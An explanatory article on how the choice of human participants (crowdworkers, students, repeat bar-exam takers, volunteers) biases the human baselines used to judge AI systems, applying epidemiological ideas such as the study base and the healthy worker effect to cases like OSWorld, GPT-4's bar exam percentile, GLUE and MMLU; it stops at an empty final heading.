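# How selection effects distort the human baselines used to judge AI systems

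## What is a human baseline, and how can the choice of people bias it?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a group of people on a task, used to judge an AI system. Researchers give the same questions or jobs to people and to a model, then compare their scores. Claims that a model has reached "human level", or is "superhuman", come from comparisons of this kind. The people tested are always a selected group, because they were recruited, agreed to take part and finished the task. If any of those steps favours more able or less able people, the human score changes, and the conclusion about the model can change too. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations and often have to rely on whoever takes part, have well-developed concepts for this error.

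### Benchmarks and their human figures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called test items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A score means little on its own, because 10% could be a strong result on a very hard test or a poor one on an easy test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses this example to explain why human baselines are useful, and adds that they "should themselves be statistically robust".

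The OSWorld benchmark shows how much can depend on the human baseline. It consists of 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, such as updating a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions or deleting the cookies that Amazon has saved, and a script checks the state of the machine after each task. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best AI agent 12.24%. The people were computer science students with basic software skills who had not used the programs before. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported that the model scored 75.0% on a revised version of the benchmark, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%".

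The margin is 2.6 points, and "human performance" here means those students' performance. Office workers who use a spreadsheet every day might well have scored above 75%, and a random sample of adults might have scored far below 72%. We can't infer either group's score from the students' results. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2%, 14 to 18 points above the students. The choice of students is a much less plausible explanation for a lead that large, though a practised user of the same software could still come closer to those scores.

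The choice of people can change when a model appears to have overtaken humans, even if its lead is now beyond dispute. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a study by the recruitment company Mercor, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified accounting tasks. They averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all its attempts. No selection of accountants could reverse that order, since nobody can score above 100%. But the study also dates the overtaking to spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. If the accountants had averaged 60%, a later model than o3 might well have been the first to pass them, and if they had averaged 75%, even GPT-5 would have fallen short.

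*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims of superhuman language understanding had no real support at the time, partly because the tests favoured the systems. It added that nobody could claim the opposite either. Models have since moved far beyond the ones it discussed, so the first conclusion is now of historical interest. The second still applies, because a flawed comparison doesn't show which side is better and so doesn't justify assuming that the humans were ahead.

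### What the figure should have measured

A human baseline can only be wrong relative to a target population, the group of people to whom the comparison should apply. Researchers disagree about which group it should be. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want the whole world population as the reference, and complain that AI research mostly relies on people who are "easy to get", such as graduate students and collaborators. A study of accountants would have a narrower target population than either.

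Selection bias is a systematic error that occurs when people's inclusion in the data is related to the result being measured. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* attributes it to how researchers choose participants or how participants choose themselves. Its example is a health study that people volunteer for. Those who know they were exposed to a suspected hazard and already feel unwell have the most reason to sign up, so the hazard looks worse than it is.

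Björk, Nilsson and colleagues (2020) note in *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* that definitions of selection bias vary within epidemiology. They also distinguish between distorting an estimate of cause and effect within a study and distorting a plain rate. Selection generally has to involve both the supposed cause and the outcome to do the first, but selection on the outcome alone is enough to do the second. A human baseline is a plain rate or mean, so selection on the outcome alone can distort it.

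Björk and colleagues also distinguish the selection a study causes from the selection that already exists in the population. For example, training and examinations determine who becomes an accountant. In a comparison with accountants, that selection is part of what is being studied, so it isn't a bias. It becomes one when someone treats the accountants' score as the score of adults in general.

### Chance and unequal conditions

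Two other faults can make a human baseline misleading, and critics often run them together with selection bias.

One kind of error is chance error. The site for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, gives a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. The site once ranked this above Claude Fable's 81.9% but has since crossed out the comparison. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of nine people would vary by about 3 points from one sample to the next through luck alone, more than the 1.8-point gap between the two scores. Chance error doesn't consistently raise or lower the baseline, and it shrinks as the number of people grows.

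The other fault is unequal test conditions, where people and AI systems get different time limits, tools or instructions. Burnell and colleagues ask that both get the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how long the human participants had and how their test differed from the model's. It separately asks how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them, and these are the details that bear on selection.

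Two hypothetical studies show how these faults differ. If researchers tested every member of the target population, there would be no chance error or bias from the choice of people, but an unfair time limit would distort the results just as much. If they instead repeated a small study a thousand times with new recruits from the same source and averaged the results, the chance error would average out, but the selection bias would remain because every repetition would draw on the same unrepresentative source.

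### Where selection enters

Selection can come in at any of these points, from recruitment to the final choice of test items:

- Who gets an invitation. Recruiters advertise on one platform, in one department or among their own contacts, and nobody else has any chance of inclusion.
- Who agrees. Pay, spare time, and confidence in the subject all affect the answer.
- Who fails the screening. Qualification tests and language requirements tend to remove weaker performers, which raises the figure.
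- Who finishes. People who are struggling have more reason to give up. If researchers drop incomplete records, the average rises.
- Which attempts count. An analyst may keep a person's best attempt, or work out how long a task takes from the successful attempts only.
- Which cases reach the record. Human figures sometimes come from existing files, such as accident reports or medical diagnoses, and these hold only what somebody noticed and wrote down.
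- Which tasks stay in the test. Benchmark builders throw out items that they consider broken, ambiguous or too easy. This can shift the human score and the model's score by different amounts.

Studies usually combine several of these filters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They came from a pre-qualified pool of people with experience in testing AI models, and were listed there as fact checkers. Participants had to be adults, fluent in English and at a desktop or laptop computer. The researchers screened out people from Italy and Germany because some of the links in the tasks did not work there. They then excluded four people who had failed attention checks, simple questions that show whether someone is reading, leaving 420.

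The four exclusions are the most visible loss in that chain, but putting them back would lower the average by less than one point even if all four had scored zero. The choice of platform, the pre-qualified pool and the use of fact checkers could have changed the result more. Those steps came before anyone started counting, so a high completion rate is reassuring about dropout but doesn't measure their effect. Whether they amount to bias depends on the target population. Experienced fact checkers may be a sensible reference for fact checking, but their scores would probably overstate how well adults in general perform.

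### The size of the bias

A short piece of algebra covers every item on the list. Let Y be a person's result, say the share of test items that the person gets right. Let S equal 1 for a person whose result enters the data and 0 for everyone else in the target population. P(S = 1) is then the share of the population in the data, and E stands for an average over the whole population. The covariance of Y and S measures how far high results and inclusion go together:

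Cov(Y, S) = E[Y × S] − E[Y] × P(S = 1)

The product Y × S equals Y for those in the data and zero for those outside it. Its average over the population is therefore the mean among the included, multiplied by their share:

E[Y × S] = E[Y | S = 1] × P(S = 1)

Substituting the second line into the first and dividing by P(S = 1) gives

E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

The mean among those included differs from the population mean by the covariance between result and inclusion, divided by the share included. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, obtain the same identity for large data sets that are not random samples. The identity is exact and needs no assumption about how results spread across people or why they took part. It also applies to attempts, cases or tasks if Y and S describe those instead of people.

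If inclusion in the sample is unrelated to the result, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. Even an odd sample, such as accountants whose surnames begin with A to F, can therefore be unbiased, since they presumably do accounts as well as the rest. But a sample that matches the profession exactly on age, sex and region will still be biased if, within each of those groups, the better accountants were keener to take part.

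### A worked example

Suppose a profession has 10,000 members. A fifth are specialists, who succeed at a certain task 90% of the time, and the rest are generalists, who succeed 50% of the time. The true mean success rate for the profession is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Researchers invite every member to take part in a baseline study. Because the task interests the specialists, 30% of them volunteer, compared with 5% of the generalists.

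| | Specialists | Generalists | Whole profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 90% | 50% | 58% |
| Rate of volunteering | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Volunteers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Specialists are 20% of the profession but 60% of the volunteers. The measured mean is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, which is 16 points above the profession's true mean of 58%. The formula gives the same answer. E[Y × S] is 0.10 × 0.74 = 0.074, and subtracting 0.58 × 0.10 = 0.058 leaves a covariance of 0.016. Dividing that by 0.10, the share of the profession who took part, gives 0.16, or 16 points.

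A model that scores 65% on this task beats the profession by 7 points and loses to the sample by 9. Everyone behaved properly in this story. The invitation went to all members, the volunteers did their honest best, and the headline "AI still behind professionals" is false. (If the researchers know who is a specialist, they can reweight the answers back to 58%.)

More volunteers would not have helped. If each volunteer makes one attempt, a 95% confidence interval around 74% runs from roughly 47% to 100% with ten volunteers, which includes the true value of 58%. With a thousand volunteers, it runs from about 71% to 77%, well above the true value. The larger study is more misleading because it puts a narrow interval around the wrong number. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves" (quoted in Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026,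 *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*).

Meng's version of the formula shows why small departures from random selection matter so much. It replaces the covariance with a correlation. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets it out as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between result and inclusion, f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the results. In the example, ρ is one third, the square root is 3 and σ is 16 points, which multiply to 16 points again. The square root depends on the share of the population that takes part, not on the raw number of participants. It is 3 at a share of 10%, about 10 at 1%, and about 100 at one in ten thousand, where even a weak correlation produces a large error. *Nonprobability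 Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that random sampling works because it keeps ρ close to zero by design. The larger the population, the closer to zero ρ stays under random sampling.

*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives an example from election polling in which the answers of 2.3 million potential voters, about 1% of the American electorate, are only as informative as a random sample of some 400 people who all respond truthfully. Kawano and colleagues ran a similar test on AI data. They used a collection of conversations in which users had graded every response from a language model, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as the others. When a sample contained 5% of the responses, the correlation between inclusion and grade had a magnitude of only 0.029, but by Meng's formula that still shifts the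 mean by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals missed the true average much more often than the expected 5% of the time.

Selection can just as easily make the baseline too low. Suppose the specialists in the example are busy and well paid, so only 5% of them volunteer, compared with 30% of the generalists. The 2,500 volunteers then include only 100 specialists, and the measured mean is 51.6%. A model that scores 55% is above the sample's mean but below the profession's. The covariance is the same size as before but negative, at −0.016. The bias is smaller, at 6.4 points, because a quarter of the profession took part instead of a tenth.

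Something like this may be common where the work is skilled and the fee is modest. The fact checkers on Prolific earned £15 an hour, which is too little to attract many senior lawyers or surgeons. A single study could also combine a low fee that keeps the best people away with a screening test that removes the worst, and the two effects would partly cancel. Nobody can tell the direction of the net bias from a description of the recruitment, or calculate it from the participants' scores, since the covariance depends on how the people outside the data would have done.

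## Which people should an AI system be compared with?

The direction of the bias depends on the target population. In the example of specialists and generalists, the volunteers' 74% was 16 points too high for the whole profession but would have been 16 points too low for the specialists alone.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers define the target population by its expertise in the subject and its familiarity with AI, justify the choice, and report how well the people they recruited match it. Labels such as "users" or "workers" are too vague for readers to tell whom the results apply to. "Expert" is nearly as vague, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires any report that calls its baseline "expert" to state the participants' specific field.

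### The candidates

The broadest comparison group is everyone, or at least all adults. It suits claims about humans in general, and most readers will take an unqualified "human-level" to be such a claim. Romero and colleagues favour the whole world population, but they concede that it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI may match this group's average more easily than it would match educated, healthy people. Behaviour common in India and China would also weigh heavily in the average.

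A baseline of educated adults removes some of this distortion. Most written tests assume that people can read well and have sat tests before. When that assumption is false, a test of reasoning partly measures access to schooling. But educated people don't set a higher standard for every ability. Romero and colleagues suggest that students who take the international PISA school tests may be above the world average at monitoring their own thinking and below it in knowledge of customs.

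For an employer, the useful comparison is with people who do the job. An accounting firm has little reason to care how well a random adult would prepare company accounts, since it would never hire one to do so.

Licence holders are a slightly different group from working practitioners, because some have retired or never practised. The argument for using them is that a regulator has already decided how good someone must be to do the work, so we can test whether the system meets that standard. Often this requires only the pass mark, not the distribution of scores above it.

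The last candidate is the people the system would replace. This group is the most relevant to deciding whether to deploy a system, because its effect is the difference between what it does and what would have happened without it. For a change to an established program, these people are likely to be its maintainers rather than contractors new to the code. For a robotaxi trip, they are ordinary drivers, including inattentive ones. They may not be professionals at all. If a tenant who can't afford a lawyer uses a chatbot to write to her landlord, the alternative is probably the letter she would have written herself.

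### The study-base principle

Epidemiologists face a similar choice in case-control studies. They compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls) to see how many in each group had some exposure, such as smoking. The controls are meant to show how common the exposure was in the population that produced the cases. If the controls come from a different population, the study can find an association that doesn't exist.

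To avoid this, Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, set out the rule that controls must represent the study base, the population and period from which the cases arose. Researchers check whether someone belongs to it by asking whether that person would have entered the study as a case if they had developed the disease at the time. In a study of male infertility, for example, infertile men become cases only if they are trying to have children and seek medical help, so the controls should be men who would also have sought help if they were infertile. Otherwise anything that makes men more likely to see a doctor could look like a cause of infertility.

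The equivalent check for an AI system is whether a person would have done the work if the system had not. Evaluators can apply it in two ways, which correspond to what Wacholder and colleagues call a primary and a secondary base. With a primary base, researchers first define a population, such as the residents of one county in one year, and then look for every case in it. An AI evaluator could likewise draw a random sample from all the accountants licensed in one state. With a secondary base, researchers start with the cases, such as the patients of one hospital, and work out who else would have gone there if they had the same disease. An evaluator could start with the jobs customers gave the system and work out who would otherwise have done each one. The second approach fits a deployment decision better, but it is harder because there is usually no record of who would have got the work.

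The principle also helps with exclusions. An exclusion rule only narrows the study base if it applies equally to cases and controls, but it can bias the result if it applies to just one group. Wacholder and colleagues criticise a study design that excluded people who had moved house from the controls but not from the cases. In an AI comparison, dropping a broken question for both the humans and the model does no harm if the claim is narrowed to match. Dropping people who ran out of time while counting the model's timeouts as failures favours the humans.

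The analogy has a limit. Wacholder and colleagues say that controls need not represent the general population, because the aim of a case-control study is to find a relation between exposure and disease. They add that representativeness is crucial for estimating how common a disease is or how a variable is distributed. A human baseline is an estimate of how a variable is distributed, so the people tested have to represent the whole target population.

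### The healthy worker effect

The healthy worker effect is the best-known case of a badly matched comparison group in epidemiology. Workers tend to have lower death rates than the general population because severely ill or disabled people are less likely to get or keep jobs. *Healthy worker effect phenomenon* (Shah, 2009) traces the observation to William Ogle in 1885. *Mortality among Fire Department of the City of New York* puts the usual gap in death rates at about 20%.

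Shah illustrates the effect with a 1965 study of British gas workers. The study used a standardised mortality ratio, in which 100 means as many deaths as national rates would predict for people of the same ages.

| Exposure to carbonised coal | Mortality ratio |
|---|---|
| Heavy | 105 |
| Intermediate | 90 |
| None | 84 |

The heavily exposed men had only 5% more deaths than expected when compared with the country as a whole, but 25% more when compared with gas workers who had no exposure (105 / 84 = 1.25). Most of the apparent harm disappears when the comparison group includes people too ill to work in a gasworks.

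Selection for skill should produce the same pattern, and probably a stronger one, since employers select for competence more directly than for health. People who are bad at a job tend not to get it, or to leave. An AI system will therefore look better at professional work when compared with adults in general than when compared with the people who do that work, just as the gasworks looked safer when compared with the national death rate.

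Shah's simplest remedy is to compare workers with other workers. This deals with selection at hiring, but *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, a study of medical radiation workers, points out that selection continues as people leave. For example, accountants with twenty years' experience are the ones who stayed. If a firm's work would otherwise go to a mix of veterans and newcomers, a baseline of veterans alone is probably too high. It could also be too low if the firm promotes its best people from routine work into management.

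### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam is a test that most American states use in licensing lawyers. Candidates can score up to 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for written work, and most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270 or slightly lower. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated version with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. Karen Sloan of Reuters reported that AI could now "outperform most law school graduates" on the exam.

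GPT-4's bar exam score was 298, but its percentile was much less certain because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the claimed rank near the 90th percentile matched a chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam. Most new graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeat takers. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) gives recent Illinois pass rates of 68% for July and 43% for February.

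Martínez then estimated GPT-4's rank in three other groups. The score is the same in every row of this table.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th for the whole exam among those who passed, but its results section gives 45th.)

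The first two rows come from charts of real results, while the other two depend on assumptions. Martínez took the official average for first-time takers on the multiple-choice part, 143.8 out of 200, and assumed the same average for the written part, because examiners scale the two parts to match. That makes the average for the whole exam 287.6. He also assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, and worked out its spread from the pass mark and pass rate in New York.

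The rank among those who passed then follows from the rank among first-time takers. If F(x) is the share of first-time takers who score below x, the share of successful candidates whom GPT-4 beat is

(F(298) − F(270)) / (1 − F(270))

GPT-4's rank at the 62nd percentile, with an average of 287.6, implies a standard deviation of about 34 points. About 30% of first-time takers would then fall below the pass mark of 270, and the formula gives (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.70, or about 46%, which agrees with the figure in the results section. The rank had to fall because excluding everyone below the pass mark removes only people whom GPT-4 had beaten.

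The 15th percentile for written work is the weakest of these estimates. Martínez calculated it using only people who scored at least 135 on the written part, half of the usual pass mark. But strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays, so some people passed the exam with a written score below 135. Including them would raise GPT-4's rank a little.

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, two of the people who had tested GPT-4, rejected the criticism. They told Reuters that the 90th percentile was if anything conservative, because they had disregarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Even if both points are right, they don't answer the objection that most of the February comparison group had probably failed the exam before. The draft of their paper had mentioned the percentile only in a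 footnote. The published version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), compares the model with pass marks and with the average student, who gets 68% of the multiple-choice questions right against GPT-4's 75.7%. Its main conclusion, that GPT-4 passed by a wide margin, doesn't depend on who sat the exam in February.

Some of the other objections don't concern selection. Two of the paper's authors marked the essays themselves, without the official marking scheme, and Martínez calculates that a written score 9 points lower would have put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that part. The prompt's wording also affected the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 reaching the 64th percentile of first-time takers when given a bare instruction and the 87th when given a carefully prepared one. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between February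 takers and successful candidates on the same questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so human scores may understate what the better candidates could do.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. For "test takers", the July figure is reasonable, although about 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters. February takers are the right group only for claims about February takers, which nobody was making. For "law school graduates", first-time takers are closer, because each person is counted only once. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, prefers first-time takers or, for comparisons with actual lawyers, those who passed. Even those who passed are an imperfect match for practising lawyers, because they had just spent months preparing for the exam. Many practising lawyers would probably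 do worse if they had to take it again without preparing.

### Legal exams since GPT-4

GPT-4's rank is now history, but newer exam results raise the same problem. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's bar exam, which admits only candidates in the top third. Five models reached the threshold, and the best of them, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, came close to the average score of admitted candidates. So these models beat most of the people who sat the exam and were still slightly below the average person who passed it. No model passed the separate exam for judges and prosecutors. (Other AI models marked the essays, which adds some uncertainty to all of this.)

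In Thailand, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared eight models with 42 students on bar exam essays. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 out of 30, close to the best students, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. The pass mark was 15 points, and 15 students reached it. According to the study, the models could be described either as matching the median student or as passing less often than the students. The second description relies on a count of two passing models out of eight, but three of the listed scores are above the mark, so the models' pass rate was slightly higher than the students'. A pass rate across eight models isn't very informative anyway, because a law firm can use the best one. The selection of models therefore matters as well as the selection of people.

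Comparing a model with the top human scorer avoids part of the selection problem, because extra weak candidates don't change the top score. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) made this comparison on four multiple-choice law exams in India, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the historical top scores on all of them. But on a written exam about court practice and procedure, all five graders gave the human answers higher marks than Gemini's.

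Both results are more than a year old, and later models have also done well against professionals on written answers. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which sixteen law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is a strong result against people who teach contract law, but it doesn't directly measure how the AI compares with lawyers who draft contracts for clients.

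The choice of comparison group matters less as scores rise. Under Martínez's assumptions, a model that scored 340 on the Uniform Bar Exam would be at about the 94th percentile of first-time takers and the 91st percentile of those who passed. GPT-4 scored lower, and its ranks in those two groups were about 17 percentile points apart.

### One baseline for every task?

Burnell and colleagues would use the same baseline for every task, their representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Their framework divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI system outperforms. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

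They give two reasons for the choice of people. The first is that sampling widely captures the full range of human ability. The second is that real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through formal education, so the sample should consist of adults with some formal education. These reasons conflict, because the education requirement excludes part of the human range. It presumably also raises the baseline on most tests. The second reason also doesn't explain why the requirement should stop at secondary school. If education matters because real tasks depend on it, a legal task would seem to call for people with a legal education.

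Suppose one adult in 200 belongs to a profession, and every member does its work better than any outsider. A system at the 99th percentile of adults would still be worse at that work than every professional. A representative sample of 1,000 adults would include only about five professionals, too few to measure the range of ability within the profession. Burnell and colleagues partly anticipate this problem when they warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human capabilities, and that even a 99th-percentile result would need further scrutiny.

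There is still a good case for their baseline on general tasks. Everyone uses memory and attention, so the median adult's score on a memory test is a meaningful baseline, and no profession specializes in remembering that could be used instead. Using the same group throughout also makes the ten results comparable. If evaluators compared a system with radiologists on perception and lawyers on reasoning, a low rank in perception might only mean that the radiologists were harder to beat.

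The proposal is weakest for one of the ten faculties, problem solving, which Burnell and colleagues define as finding solutions to "domain-specific problems". Most adults would be guessing at a problem in contract law or tax accounting, so their median would be a very low bar. But Burnell and colleagues don't ask anyone to base hiring or deployment decisions on that comparison, and they write that cognitive tests are no substitute for evaluating a system on the actual work it will do. A representative sample of adults is a reasonable choice for describing a system's general abilities, but a system that is going to do accounts should be compared with the accountants who would otherwise do them.

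## What goes wrong when the humans are crowdworkers or whoever is easy to reach?

Most human baselines come from a convenience sample, a group that researchers chose because it was easy to reach, rather than from a random sample of adults or of a profession such as accountants. The group may consist of students, users of a web forum, or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Whether the choice of sample matters depends mostly on the task.

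### How a crowdworker gets into the data

Joining a crowdwork platform takes a computer, free time and enough literacy to follow written instructions, and it mainly attracts people who find the pay worthwhile. Crowdworkers therefore include few adults who read poorly, which raises the human score on an everyday reading test, and few tax lawyers, which lowers the score on a test of tax law.

Researchers then filter the members by their record. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whoever posts a task can reject the finished work, and later employers can check each worker's acceptance rate. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that workers for ReCoRD, a reading test, needed at least 50 earlier tasks and a 95% acceptance rate, and had to be in the United States, Canada or Britain. *Reading dies in complexity*, a study of online news readers, required workers to have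 a 95% rating on at least 500 tasks, answer an open-ended question and pass a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots). Such rules should raise the score by removing careless workers, but they also remove newcomers and leave people who have done hundreds of online tasks. Nobody knows the size of the effect in these two cases, because the excluded workers never took the test.

The remaining workers choose from the tasks on offer. For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues advertised a study "on predicting criminal behavior". Someone who follows crime news might click on that, while someone who finds the subject upsetting might not. These choices could raise or lower the human score.

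A qualification test has a clearer effect. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language tests, admitted only workers who had finished five practice tasks and scored at or above the median of everyone in training. If practice scores and main scores both follow a normal distribution, keeping the top half raises the average by

increase = 0.80 × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the main scores, r is their correlation with the practice scores, and 0.80 is how many standard deviations the top half's average lies above the overall average. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.5, the human score rises by 4 points. Removing only the bottom fifth would lower the 0.80 to 0.35 and raise the score by less than 2 points.

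Attention checks are the last selection step, and they can remove many people. Lin and colleagues analysed only the 71% of participants who passed both attention checks. In one part of the study, those who passed made correct predictions 64% of the time. If 29% of the recruits in that part failed the checks and guessed at random, including them would have lowered the figure to about 60%. A study of what people can do when they try should still drop anyone who clicked without reading. But if the target population is sometimes inattentive when doing the real job, dropping inattentive participants overstates how well that population performs.

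Low pay probably works in the opposite direction, because it gives people little reason to try. ReCoRD's workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The creators of SQuAD, another reading test, paid $9 an hour and advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. (Some workers now also secretly use AI to answer, which makes their scores hard to interpret at all.)

### Who is on the platforms

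The 524 Mechanical Turk workers in *Reading dies in complexity* had an average age of 41.7, and the oldest was 77. About 54% were men, 76% were white and 11% were Black. They were only somewhat younger and more male than American adults, and researchers can partly correct such imbalances by reweighting. Differences that a demographic questionnaire doesn't record, such as test-taking practice and patience with dull instructions, are more worrying.

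Differences between countries are larger. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which are a small and unusual part of humanity. Romero and colleagues think the criticism applies even more strongly to AI research than to psychology. They add that even PISA and TIMSS, international studies with carefully chosen samples, under-represent the world's variation in schooling. ReCoRD allowed workers from only three countries, all rich and mostly English-speaking. That restriction is reasonable for a test of English reading, as long as nobody reports the result as the performance of "humans".

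### How early language benchmarks got their human scores

GLUE was a set of nine tests of English, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired workers to take the tests through Hybrid, a platform similar to Mechanical Turk. Workers practised on 20 examples per test and had to score 65% to continue. The threshold was a weak filter, because the practice page had a button that revealed the correct answers and workers could change their own after pressing it. Five workers then labelled each item, for up to 500 items per test, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. The humans averaged 87.1 and the best AI system, BigBird, averaged 83.9.

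Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate, and the grammar test results support them. In an earlier study, linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on the same kind of sentences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The crowdworkers scored 66.4. BigBird scored 65.4, 1 point below the crowdworkers and about 6 below the linguists. A system that scored 69 would have been better or worse than humans depending on which group the benchmark's creators had hired. Some of the gap between the two groups could be luck, since the linguists judged only 200 sentences.

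Other gaps had less to do with who the people were. On the question-pair test, BigBird got 89.6% right and the workers 80.4%. But the systems had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman retrained a slightly older system, BERT, on only 1,000 pairs, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.8%, below the workers. Hiring better-educated workers might not have closed the gap, because they would still have had far less preparation than the systems.

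Taking a majority vote can also raise the human score. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. The "human" score on GLUE is therefore the score of a small group voting together. For most of its tests, *SuperGLUE* also took a majority vote of five workers, after removing the weaker half of its workforce.

By early 2023, AI systems outscored the humans on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* looked up where the human scores came from. Five of the ten tests are below, each with the best result among the five leading systems at the time.

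| Test | People behind the human score | Humans | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Mechanical Turk workers at or above the training median | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| ReCoRD (reading) | 2,257 Mechanical Turk workers | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC (reading) | Four native speakers, pay unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC (word meanings) | Annotators who were not lexicographers | 80.0 | 77.7 |
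| COPA (cause and effect) | Mechanical Turk workers at or above the training median | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The critique argues that such figures don't make clear what "human performance" means, because benchmark creators often left out how many people they had hired, from where and with what background. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the critique suggests that low wages may have lowered some scores. That is plausible but unproven, because the badly paid and well-paid workers did different tests. The complaint about sample size is stronger. The BoolQ workers answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test. Sampling error alone gives their 89% score a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 95%, which includes the best system's 92.4%.

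Limited training and low pay probably lowered the human score, which favoured the machines, but the median rule and the majority vote raised it.

The clearest example of a low baseline comes from MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) reported that "unspecialized humans" from Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. Guessing gives 25%, so if the workers guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to only about 13% of the questions. The paper also estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score of people who take the real exams where possible (about 87% for the American medical licensing exam) and "an educated guess" elsewhere.

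GPT-3, the largest model tested without further training, scored 43.9% on MMLU. It beat the crowdworkers by 9 points and trailed the expert estimate by 46. According to Romero and colleagues, leading models reached around 90% by late 2024. So AI passed the human level in 2020 if the baseline is crowdworkers, or about four years later if it is experts. The later date is more informative, because few people care whether a model knows more about law and medicine than people who haven't studied them.

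### Crowdworkers in place of judges

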